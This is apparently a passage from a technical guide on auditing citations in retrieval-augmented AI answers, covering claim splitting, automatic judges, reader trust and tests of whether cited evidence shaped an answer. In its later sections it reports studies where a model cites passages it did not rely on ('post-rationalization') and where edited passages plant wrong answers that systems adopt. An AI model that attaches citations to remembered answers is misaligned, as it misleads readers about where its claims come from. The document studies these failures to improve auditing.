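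Some of this gain may come from the scoring, which counts a unit as relevant if any part of it is, so longer units pass more easily. Longer units also give the auditor more to read, and a citation to a whole report or a ten-page section may be correct but take too long to check. A reasonable compromise is to let the model cite a paragraph by its label and quote the decisive words, so that the auditor knows where to look and has the context.

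### Labelling the kind of link

An auditor can work faster knowing how the answer used a source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, train a model to follow each sentence with one or more triples of the form

(document identifier, sentence identifier, relation)

where the relation is quotation, compression or inference. Each calls for a different check:

| Relation | Example from the pump rules | What to check |
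|---|---|---|
| Quotation: copies or closely paraphrases a source sentence | "Logs for pumps installed before 2019 must be kept for seven years." | Whether the wording matches |
| Compression: summarises one or more source sentences | "Keep logs for five years, or seven if the pump predates 2019." | Whether every detail is in the sources and no condition is missing |
| Inference: draws a conclusion from the sources | "Keep the logs for P-14 for seven years." | Whether the conclusion follows and every premise has a citation |

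A program can do most of the checking for quotations, although a close paraphrase will fail an exact comparison. Inferences need the most human attention. In the example, the auditor has to find the installation date in E3 and apply the rule in E2 to it.

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 12,540 answers with labelled links, which GPT-4o had proposed and human experts had checked. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers for resembling the reference answer and for having the right triples. A triple is correct only if all three parts are right. If the reference lists E2 and E3 as inferences, and the model labels E2 as a quotation and E3 as an inference, only one of its two triples is correct, so precision, recall and their harmonic mean, F1, are all 1/2.

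GenProve, the trained model, reached an F1 of 51.2 out of 100, ahead of GLM-4.5 (44.6), Gemini 2.5 Pro (42.9) and GPT-5 (17.9). The other models had only instructions, while GenProve had trained on the same dataset, so some of its lead probably comes from having learned the annotators' choices. Most models did best on quotations and much worse on inferences, which are also the hardest links to check.

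The model assigns the labels and can get them wrong. Wei and colleagues show a case where the model cited relevant evidence but gave the wrong relation. Comparing the wording will expose an inference mislabeled as a quotation, but if the inference is labeled as a compression, the auditor may look for details in the source and overlook the reasoning. The auditor can use the label to decide which check to do first, but should still do the others.

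### Pointing to a place on a PDF page

Text labels are less useful when the evidence is in a chart or a scanned table. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can cite a region of a page by giving the coordinates of a rectangle around it. The benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging about 41 pages each. To identify the essential regions, an automated process hid each piece of evidence in turn and checked whether a strong model could still answer.

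The main score gives credit only if both the answer and the cited region are right. The table shows five of the 20 models, with all scores out of 100. The answer score is an average grade, so the difference between the columns is not exactly the share of right answers with wrong citations.

| Model | Answer score | Answer and region both right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
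| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on its answers but was much worse at showing where they came from. Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its citations were rarely usable. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, among other models, to collect the evidence for the benchmark, which may have given the Gemini models an advantage.

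Writing coordinates, like counting character offsets, is better left to a program. Software that divides a page into regions such as paragraphs, tables and figures already has the location of each one. It could number the regions, let the model cite "region 14", and then fill in the page and coordinates. The model could still choose the wrong region, but it would no longer miss the right one because of a bad coordinate.

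## Checking an answer against its package, step by step

An answer can cite only real entries and still make claims that those entries don't support. Suppose an employee asks how long the company keeps inspection logs and who reviews them. The package's only entry, E1, is the five-year rule, and the model answers, "Logs must be kept for five years [E1]. The site manager reviews them [E1]." Both citations lead to the same authentic sentence, but it doesn't mention a site manager.

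### The procedure

Auditing this answer takes seven steps. Some are exact, so any two correct programs will get the same result. The rest require a person or a model to judge.

| Step | Exact or judgement | Result for the pump answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Resolve each label to its entry | Exact | Both labels lead to pump-rules/v3/s1 |
| 2. Confirm the source version | Exact | The stored text of version 3 has the recorded hash |
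| 3. Match the snippet to the text at its offsets | Exact | Characters 0–44 match |
| 4. Split the answer into claims | Judgement | "Inspection logs must be kept for five years" and "The site manager reviews the inspection logs" |
| 5. Test each claim against its cited source text | Judgement | The text supports the five-year claim but not the manager claim |
| 6. List claims without a citation | Exact, once the claims are fixed | None |
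| 7. Reopen the surrounding text | Fetching is exact, reading needs judgement | The next sentence requires seven years for pumps installed before 2019, and no sentence mentions a manager |

The audit finds one supported claim that needs a qualification and one unsupported claim. A program that stopped after step 3 would report two valid citations out of two. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar gap in research reports from 14 models. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of the links worked, but the scores for whether the cited pages backed the facts ranged from 24% to 77%.

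Step 6 is needed because leaving out a citation can improve a score. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, use the TREC scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for full, partial and no support. Precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, and recall is the total divided by the number of sentences. The pump answer scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 on both. If the model had left the label off the sentence about the manager, recall would still be 0.5, but precision would rise to 1. Someone also has to decide which sentences need a citation, because some, such as "Great question!", do not.

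Step 7 checks for context that the packer cut. An auditor can start with the neighbouring sentences and the section heading, then check the omission record. Models that search the web have a related problem when they rely on search results without opening the pages. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found unfaithful citations in 6.4% of the answers that models wrote from search snippets alone, compared with 1.6% to 2.3% of other answers. The models chose when to open a page, so the questions may also have differed between these groups.

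### Splitting the answer into claims

The score depends on whether the judge checks whole sentences or individual claims. A judge who requires support for each whole sentence would give the original answer one out of two, but would give it 0 if the model had joined its two sentences with "and". A judge who counts individual claims would give one out of two either way.

Splitting too finely causes other errors. The seven-year rule could become "Some pumps were installed before 2019" and "Logs must be kept for seven years". The second claim loses its condition, so it contradicts the five-year rule. Each claim should keep its conditions, dates and units, and the splitter should replace pronouns such as "them" with what they refer to.

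Researchers split answers into claims differently, which makes their support rates hard to compare. Mody treated each statement as one claim after removing its citation labels. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) let human annotators decide what counted as a claim within a sentence.

Because splitting can change the wording, the record should also show where each claim came from in the answer. In the pump answer, the original words of the two claims are at 0–32 and 39–68. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) store this position with a hash of the claim, and combine it with hashes of the evidence and the run log. This guards against attaching a valid citation to a claim from another answer. When they swapped claims between records, a system that kept citations and logs separately detected 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run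 number raised this to 23%, and the combined record detected 99%.

### How automatic judges go wrong

Mody's entailment model reads at most 512 tokens, including the claim. The answering model's uncompressed input on ASQA averaged 798 tokens, so a statement that cites all five passages probably won't fit. If the supporting sentence is cut off, the judge will report no support. It may also wrongly accept "All inspection logs must be kept for five years" if a long section begins with the five-year rule and the exception at the end is cut off. A program can prevent silent truncation by counting the tokens first and marking any verdict that used only part of the evidence.

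**Evidence spread over passages.** Testing long evidence in pieces avoids truncation but can separate facts that must be read together. The claim "The logs for P-14 must be kept for seven years" depends on both the exception and the pump's installation date, so a judge that reads one passage at a time will find at best partial support in each. At TREC, the judges checked only the first passage cited for each sentence because checking every cited passage would have cost too much.

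**Negation and changed details.** The simplest support test counts shared words. Hu and colleagues include one that accepts a claim if at least half its words appear in the source. "Inspection logs need not be kept for five years" contradicts the five-year rule, but it passes because seven of its nine words appear in the rule. In their tests, the exact checks rejected all 144 records with damage such as a wrong offset or an altered quotation, but the shared-word test accepted all 16 claims written to pass it without support.

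On 20 other cases, the word count accepted 8 of 11 unsupported claims. Adding a check for conflicting numbers, names and statements reduced that to none, without rejecting any more of the supported claims. On 384 pairs labelled by independent judges, a check of this type still accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims.

Mody used the same entailment model to recover missing source links and to score the citations. If such a model tends to miss differences between numbers, it may link a seven-year claim to a five-year rule and then score that citation as correct. Using different models for the two steps helps only if they make different mistakes, so a sample of human labels is still necessary.

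### A correction that changed the score but no answers

The scoring rule can be wrong even when the judge's verdicts stay the same. Before it was corrected, Mody's scoring code could credit a citation when the joined passages did not entail the statement.

Suppose a statement cites passages A and B, and the judge labels it as entailed by A alone, but not by B alone or by A and B together. The old code credited A and gave the statement a precision of 1/2, while the corrected code gives it 0.

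Mody rescored the saved answers without generating any new ones, and applied both rules to the same entailment scores so that only the rule differed:

| Question set, full context | Old rule | Corrected rule | Questions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.5622 | 0.5086 | 98 of 944 |
| QASPER | 0.4992 | 0.4826 | 61 of 976 |

The drop on ASQA is larger than the difference of about 0.02 between full text and sentence selection at the one-quarter budget. A comparison that used the old code for one method and the new code for the other could therefore be misleading.

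The correction makes the code match the definition, but the lower score isn't necessarily closer to the truth. For each affected question, the judge accepted at least one passage alone but rejected the joined passages. The new rule uses the second verdict, which may be wrong. An operator should save the answers, the evidence and the judge's individual scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation after finding an error.

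### How strict the judge is

The choice of judge can matter more than the scoring rule. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five automatic judges check the same cited answers about scientific papers. The share of citations that the judges called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The researchers also tested the judges on 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels:

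| Judge | Supported pairs accepted | Unsupported pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa entailment model | 25% | 97% |

The strict judges catch nearly every bad citation but reject most of the good ones. Mody's scores also come from a DeBERTa model, so they may understate support. But the labelled pairs were probably harder than ordinary citations, since a judge that rejected three-quarters of all good citations would have flagged far more than 18% of the citations in the answers.

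The judges also disagreed about which citations to flag. For three of them, agreement was between 0.27 and 0.30. For example, if two judges each flag ten citations and share three, their agreement is 2 × 3/(10 + 10) = 0.30. An operator who changes judges would therefore send people a mostly different list to review.

Goo and colleagues propose choosing the cut-off from human labels instead of accepting the judge's default:

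1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Have the judge give each one a support score, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the acceptable chance of missing an unsupported citation.
4. Set the cut-off at the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
5. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, k is 90. A new unsupported citation's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions relative to the labelled scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th-lowest labelled score.

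This works only if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones, so a hospital shouldn't reuse a cut-off chosen on legal documents. The method also doesn't limit how many supported citations get flagged, so a weak judge can meet the target while people may still have to review much of the answer themselves.

### How well human and model judges agree

Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o with trained human judges from NIST on answers that 45 systems gave to 36 questions. Each judge read a sentence and the first passage it cited, then rated the passage's support for the sentence as full, partial or none.

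| How the human judges worked | Pairs judged | Same label as GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6,742 | 56% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 4,165 | 72% |

Some of the higher agreement in the second row may come from people accepting the label they were shown. The two rows also cover different questions.

Agreement looks weaker after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) does this with the formula

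κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Given how often each side used each label, they would agree about 34% of the time by chance when people worked from scratch. The 56% therefore corresponds to κ = (0.56 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.33. The people chose "no support" for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%.

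The human judges may not have been right when they disagreed with GPT-4o. Another person rechecked 537 of the disagreements without seeing either label. Among those from the first condition, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31%. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence, or labeled a claim partially supported because the passage was on the same topic. The human judges sometimes missed a statement in the middle of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew. One human judge found no support for the claim that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages.

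Thakur and colleagues conclude that model judges can be a reliable alternative to human ones. The recheck only partly supports this, because it relied on one person and didn't cover cases where both sides agreed on a wrong label. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o much more often than with the human judges, which suggests that language models share some errors and that a second model is not a fully independent check.

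Rankings of whole systems were more reliable. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was above 0.79 between the human and GPT-4o rankings. The next year's evaluation used GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and model rankings again largely agreed, with more variation on individual questions. This agreement is good enough for choosing between systems, but an auditor has to judge a single answer, where errors don't average out.

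Other recent studies report much higher agreement:

- In *Verifiable by Construction*, two people and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations. Each pair of judges agreed on 89% to 91% of them, with κ between 0.81 and 0.86.
- *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini with the majority view of three people on several kinds of citation failure, and found κ between 0.79 and 0.88.
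- *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports κ of 0.82 between a model and a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal reports.

Part of the difference probably comes from the task. A short quotation is easier to judge than a passage of 500 to 1,000 characters, and the newer studies define their labels more specifically.

A judge that agrees closely with people on ordinary cases may agree with them less on subtle errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people about medical concepts (κ = 0.78), but much less after researchers altered the concepts (κ = 0.24). An operator should therefore test a judge on deliberately damaged claims, such as the pump rules with a changed number or a missing condition.

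### What readers do with citations

Most readers don't check an answer's citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Participants checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.8%. Hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking, so even fewer people may have read a source.

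In a small study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students used nine chatbots with explicit instructions to evaluate the accuracy of the answers. They still hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references in every system. The rates were highest with ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5.

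Citations also raise trust when they are wrong. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw answers with links taken at random from other people's questions. They trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with no links. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 people in the United States, using answers from Google's AI Overviews. Reference links increased trust and willingness to share the answer, and invalid links increased both as much as valid ones did. The effect on trust was clear for three of the nine topics, including inflation policy, but not for others such as vaccines. The two experiments differ on whether people trust answers with bad links less than answers with good ones, perhaps because a random web address can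 look irrelevant while an invented one can look plausible.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which verifying sources helped people decide when to rely on an AI answer, though some still relied on wrong answers. Ding and colleagues found that people who checked an answer trusted it less. The researchers interpret checking as a sign of doubt, but seeing a poor source could also have caused the doubt.

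The form of the evidence affects how long a check takes. Worledge and colleagues timed 31 annotators as they decided whether the cited sources supported each sentence of an answer. Checking took over 40% longer when the answer paraphrased its sources instead of quoting them. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote without sources, with citations added afterwards, took about three times as long as quoted ones. They also had more citations, 3.1 on average compared with 1.2. The extra citations don't fully explain the difference, because Gemini's sentences had one each and still took longer to check than the researchers' own paraphrases. Readers found the more heavily rewritten answers more useful, so quoting everything would make answers less useful to them.

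Precise links also save time. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), people took 1.98 minutes to check a text that linked its details to the source data, and 2.50 minutes to check one without links. With the links, they reported less effort and slightly more confidence.

Since most people won't open a source, the program should show the decisive words from the source beside each claim. Before the answer appears, the program should also remove any citation that fails the support test, because a citation label alone can make a false claim more convincing. In the pump answer, the sentence about the site manager would have a note instead of a link, saying that the cited rule doesn't support it. The five-year sentence would appear with the wording of the rule and the exception for older pumps.

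## Testing whether the cited evidence shaped the answer

A support check compares an answer with its sources, but it can't show where the model got the answer. A model can answer from its training and then cite a source that agrees, as in the Berlin example in the first section. This could happen even with the pump rules. If the model answers "seven years" for pump P-14 and cites E2 (the exception) and E3 (the installation date), the number may still have come from its training rather than E2, because many organisations keep records for seven years.

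To test whether the cited evidence shaped the answer, an auditor has to run the model again with changed evidence. If the system adds citations after writing the answer, there is nothing to test, because those citations record what a search found, not how the model reached the answer.

### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, use the term "post-rationalization" for adding citations to a remembered answer. Their experiment relies on a simple expectation: a passage that doesn't support a statement should not attract a citation for it. They tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources, on real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The experiment has four steps:

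1. The model answers from five retrieved passages and cites them. For example, it answers that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers add the cited words, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that doesn't support the statement, such as one about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answers again with the doctored passage among its sources.
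4. If the new answer repeats the statement, the researchers check whether it cites the doctored passage for it.

In this example it did, alongside the two real sources. The table gives the totals.

| Passage that received the extra words | Answers that repeated the statement | Cited the doctored passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
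| Cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of doctored passages that fooled the model (273 of 476, in the second row), not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

A fairly innocent explanation for the large gap between the first row and the others is that a name obviously out of place at the end of a passage about Nixon can look like evidence at the end of a passage about *Rocky*. Wallat and colleagues checked for this by giving the model only the doctored passage. It reproduced the statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the passages it originally cited, so most doctored passages probably didn't contain the claim. Oddly, the model also often failed to reproduce its statement from its own cited sources. The researchers think unstable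 text generation and unfaithful original citations may both contribute.

The experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but not that the answers came from memory. The model may have taken "Carl Weathers" from passages 1 and 2 and then added a third, useless citation. The experiment also covers only one model, which is now old. Wallat and colleagues recommend that a model answering from memory either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source.

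### Removing a passage

A more direct test is to remove the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. If the software can read the model's probabilities, it can measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

influence of r = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over the possible answers a

Here P(a) is the probability of answer a with the full package, and Q(a) is its probability without passage r. The result is 0 if removing r makes no difference, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Suppose the model has only two possible answers for P-14:

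| Package | "Seven years" | "Five years" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three entries | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Without E2, the exception | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |
| Without E3, the installation date | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.23 |

Both entries influenced the answer, E2 more than E3. A simpler measure is the drop in the probability of the answer the model gave, which is 0.8 for E2 and 0.3 for E3.

Some systems don't provide these probabilities. In that case a program can only compare the text of the old and new answers. Faizan and Alharthi do this in ProvenAI with the score

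influence of r = 0.8 · (1 − word overlap) + 0.2 · (1 − citation overlap)

where both overlaps are Jaccard overlaps between the two answers. This score misses the influence of E3 in the table, because the model's most likely answer is "seven years" with or without it. Faizan and Alharthi acknowledge this weakness and illustrate it with the same probabilities, although they give the divergence as 0.092 when their formula gives 0.23.

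Harmless rewording also affects the score. Suppose the original answer is "Keep the logs for seven years" and the citations stay the same. Changing the answer to "Keep the logs for five years" gives a score of 0.23. Rewording it as "The logs must be kept for seven years" gives 0.36, although the meaning hasn't changed.

Faizan and Alharthi prove that when the model is confident, a change in the text reflects a real change in the probabilities. If the model gives its preferred next token a probability of at least 1 − ε at every step, the divergence at the first changed token is at least 2(1/2 − ε)², or 0.32 for ε = 0.1. But the proof applies to any changed token, including one that only rewords the sentence.

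#### The ProvenAI case

ProvenAI's evidence about influence comes from a single question with ten retrieved documents. The question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents that the benchmark marks as necessary. The removal test then sorted the ten documents as follows:

| | Influential | Not influential |
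|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 | 1 |
| Not cited | 7 | 1 |

These scores are only weak evidence that citations and influence can differ. The threshold for "influential" is normally the median score for that question, so about half the documents will pass however small their effects. Here eight passed, which is possible only if several documents tied at the median.

The average score was 0.97 out of 1. If that average covers all ten documents, every document scored at least 0.65, including the cited one labelled as not influential. Removing almost any document apparently changed most of the words, perhaps because the model phrased its explanation differently each time. Faizan and Alharthi describe the result as showing sensitivity of the answer and citations, not token-level dependence.

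ProvenAI switched off the removal test for its main run of 7,405 questions because the test would have needed about 11 model runs per question. The aggregate influence score of zero in its results reflects that choice, so the paper doesn't show how often cited documents lack influence.

### Passages that duplicate or depend on each other

Removing one passage at a time can mislead even with exact probabilities. Suppose the package contains two copies of the seven-year rule from different documents. If the program removes either copy, the model still has the other and the answer stays the same. Both copies score 0, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

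The opposite problem arises when the answer depends on two passages together. If it requires both the exception and the installation date, removing either passage can lower the answer's probability as much as removing both. Each passage then gets credit for the whole drop, so the sum of their scores overstates their combined effect.

Random removals handle duplicates better. *ContextCite*, published by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues in 2024, removes random groups of passages many times and records how likely the original answer is each time. It then fits a linear model of the form

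score ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it was not. The weight wᵢ estimates how much passage i contributes. The fit is sparse, meaning that it sets most weights to zero so that only a few passages stand out. According to Faizan and Alharthi, its developers found that removing high-scoring passages lowered the answer's probability more than removing low-scoring ones.

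For a simple comparison, take two passages and use the answer's probability as the score. The probability is 0.9 when the model has what it needs and 0.1 otherwise, and each of the four combinations of passages occurs equally often. An ordinary linear fit gives these results:

| What the model needs | Drop when one passage is removed | Weight from random removals |
|---|---|---|
| Either passage | 0 for each | 0.4 for each |
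| Both passages | 0.8 for each | 0.4 for each |

The random removals detect the duplicates that the first test missed. But the weights are the same in both rows, so an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell whether the passages are interchangeable or both necessary. Running both tests distinguishes the two cases. For a package with only a few entries, trying every combination may be simplest.

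### Searching for a small set that reproduces the answer

An auditor may prefer a short list of sentences to a table of weights. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) search for a small part of the source text from which the same model gives the same answer. One of their applications is a database of police records, where journalists have to check files that can run to dozens of pages to confirm which officers used force.

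The BLIP software first divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. In the simplest version, it adds blocks in that order until the model reproduces its original answer. It then tries to delete sentences, starting with one and doubling the number after each success. If a deletion changes the answer, the software restores those sentences and goes back to trying one at a time. It stops when it can't remove any single sentence without changing the answer.

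Models did much worse than BLIP when Lin and colleagues asked them which sentences their answers came from. On average across five question sets, the listed sentences reproduced the answer 74% of the time for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. BLIP's sentence sets always reproduce the answer because the software tests them before returning them. They contained 3% to 11% of the original text. In a small study, eight people rated these sets 4.75 out of 5 on average for usefulness in checking answers, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by ordinary retrieval.

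A set can reproduce the answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when a paper was published. A sentence from the reference list can lead the model to the right year even though the sentence gives the date of a different paper. BLIP can return several sets so that a person can reject such coincidences.

A small set can also omit something the auditor needs. For example, the number 3 alone is enough to reproduce the average of the numbers 1 to 5. Similarly, if someone asks about a pump installed in 2021, the five-year rule alone may be enough for the model to answer "five years". The search would then discard the 2019 exception and the pump's installation date, but the auditor needs both to confirm that the exception doesn't apply.

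The search also doesn't prove that the model used the selected sentences in the original run, because the same information elsewhere in the text could have supplied the answer. When Lin and colleagues added random sentences back to the sets, the answer changed in roughly one case in ten. An operator should also ask the question without any text. If the model gives the same answer, it didn't need the documents, and a set that reproduces the answer can't show where the answer came from.

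### Comparing four amounts of evidence

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, includes the no-text run in a test of whole systems. The same model answers the same questions with no evidence, with the full text, with retrieved chunks, and with only the passages that human annotators marked as necessary, which serve as the ideal package. The table shows how well the answers matched the reference answers on 200 HotpotQA questions, where 1 is a perfect score.

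| Model | No evidence | Full text | Retrieved | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.241 | 0.733 | 0.590 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.301 | 0.689 | 0.558 | 0.795 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.291 | 0.668 | 0.561 | 0.791 |

Without reading anything, the models already scored between 0.24 and 0.30. Someone who saw only the 0.590 for Qwen2.5-14B's retrieved passages might credit all of it to the evidence, but more than a third of that score was available without any. Xia corrects for this by calculating how much of the possible improvement each condition achieves:

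share recovered = (score − score with no evidence) / (ideal score − score with no evidence)

For Qwen2.5-14B with retrieved passages, this share is (0.590 − 0.241) / (0.767 − 0.241), or 0.66. With the full text, it is 0.94. Xia calculates the share within groups of similar questions and then averages, which gives slightly lower values, 0.64 and 0.91.

Retrieval did worse than the full text here, probably because three retrieved chunks often lacked part of the evidence. Retrieval did better on synthetic questions, where the same three models scored close to zero with no evidence, 0.51 to 0.54 with the full text and 0.85 to 0.99 with retrieved chunks. The facts in those questions were invented, so the models couldn't know them in advance, and the main difficulty was finding them in a long text.

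The formula has no useful meaning when the ideal evidence doesn't improve the score. For Qwen2.5-14B this happened in 9 of the 38 HotpotQA groups, all made up of questions comparing two things. The model scored about 0.70 on those groups with no evidence. The question about Derrickson and Wood is also a comparison, with only two plausible answers, so ProvenAI's case would have benefited from a run without documents.

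These scores describe groups of questions, so they can't show whether a particular answer came from memory. To examine a single answer, an operator can repeat the four runs on it and compare the results.

### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

A model can give the same answer from memory after a passage is removed, so changing the passage gives a clearer signal. If the program changes "seven" to "nine" in E2 and the model then answers "nine years", the new number almost certainly came from E2.

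*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to fifteen systems. It first finds the questions that each system answers correctly without documents, then gives the system a passage in which one statement has been edited to support a particular wrong answer, and counts how often the system adopts that answer. The test uses two alternative instructions. One tells the system to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seem mistaken, and the other allows it to rely on what it already knows. In one example, the edited passage supports "Uncharted" instead of "Tomb Raider", and the model adopts the wrong answer only under the first instruction.

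The table shows how often five of the systems adopted the planted answer on TriviaQA questions, averaged over three positions of the edited words.

| System | Told to follow the documents | Allowed to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3% | 26.0% |
| Search-R1, a search agent | 49.6% | 41.3% |

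The stronger models usually did not adopt the planted answer, even when told to follow the documents. For well-known facts, a correct answer with a matching citation is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on the document. This is probably less of a problem for private material such as the pump rules, where the model has less memorized information to draw on.

A model that keeps its original answer may still have read the passage and rejected it, so this test can't show that a passage had no effect. The test also didn't cover citations, so it doesn't repeat the Command-R+ experiment on newer models. Some edits were also flawed. Human annotators reviewed 1,000 edited passages, and 88.1% passed every check, including one for whether the passage supported the wrong answer.

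Telling a model to rely more heavily on its documents, as an operator might in response to these results, can make it adopt more of their errors. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, Zhou and colleagues found that this instruction increased the rate at which the models replaced a right answer with the planted wrong one by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. They found no clear increase in how often correct documents fixed wrong answers.

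### Signals from inside the model

All these tests require extra runs, but a model's internal values are available from the original run, at least for models whose parameters are public. The most commonly used of these values is attention, the weights the model places on different parts of its input.

Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, study language models that choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. They train a small linear model to predict, from attention weights, how much the probability of the chosen answer would drop if a given sentence or table row were removed. To get the training data, they remove sentences and rows one at a time from a set of documents and measure each drop. After training, the method ranks the evidence during the same run that produces the answer, adding only 2% to 7% to the time.

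Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 3,279 questions with human-marked evidence. The method found this evidence more often than the removal test used to train it, especially when the evidence appeared more than once or the model could answer without the documents. But they say they aim to find evidence relevant to the question, which is different from evidence that influenced the model. The method often found the right passage even when the model gave the wrong answer.

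A method that highlights the evidence human annotators would choose can show a reader where to look, but that evidence may not have influenced the model's answer. Suppose a source states a five-year rule with an exception, and the model ignores the exception and wrongly answers "five years". A method that highlights the exception has found the right evidence for the question, but possibly the wrong explanation for the answer. Agreement with human annotators therefore can't confirm an influence score. A better check is to remove or edit the highlighted passage and see whether the answer changes.

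Internal signals can also mislead the people or programs that read them. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) used interpretability tools to describe what happened inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model, as it processed 60 policy passages. A second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then wrote audit reports on the passages and could cite these descriptions as evidence.

With the internal descriptions, the reports contained an average of 10.1 citations, compared with 3.9 when the second model had only notes based on the passage. But human reviewers' average score for how well the reports tied their claims to the passage fell from 4.52 to 3.25 out of 5. Using both kinds of evidence brought that score back to 4.50 and made the reports slightly more useful, although the reviewers still found more misuse of evidence than with the passage notes alone.

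Yoo also gave the second model internal descriptions that belonged to a different passage. The model still cited them about as often, 9.7 times per report. Of these 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 out of 5 for both correctness and misuse of evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The model could write a mostly correct report by reading the passage and then attach irrelevant technical evidence to it.

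The same control would work for an ordinary evidence package. An operator can swap some entries for ones from another question and see whether the model still cites them.

### When support is enough

An employee who only wants to know how long to keep P-14's logs can reasonably ignore whether the cited evidence shaped the answer. If E2 and E3 are accurate and current, and together imply seven years, the claim is justified however the model arrived at it. The employee can rely on the answer even if it isn't grounded in the sense used here, which also requires influence. Support is also easier for outsiders to check, because they need only the documents, while a test of influence requires the same model, instructions and settings.

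Influence matters when the question is about the system's behaviour. If the company changes the seven-year rule to ten years, a model that relied on E2 will probably give the new period, but one that relied on a memorised "seven years" may repeat it. A support check could catch that error only after the model had made it, whereas an editing test could reveal the risk before the rule changed.

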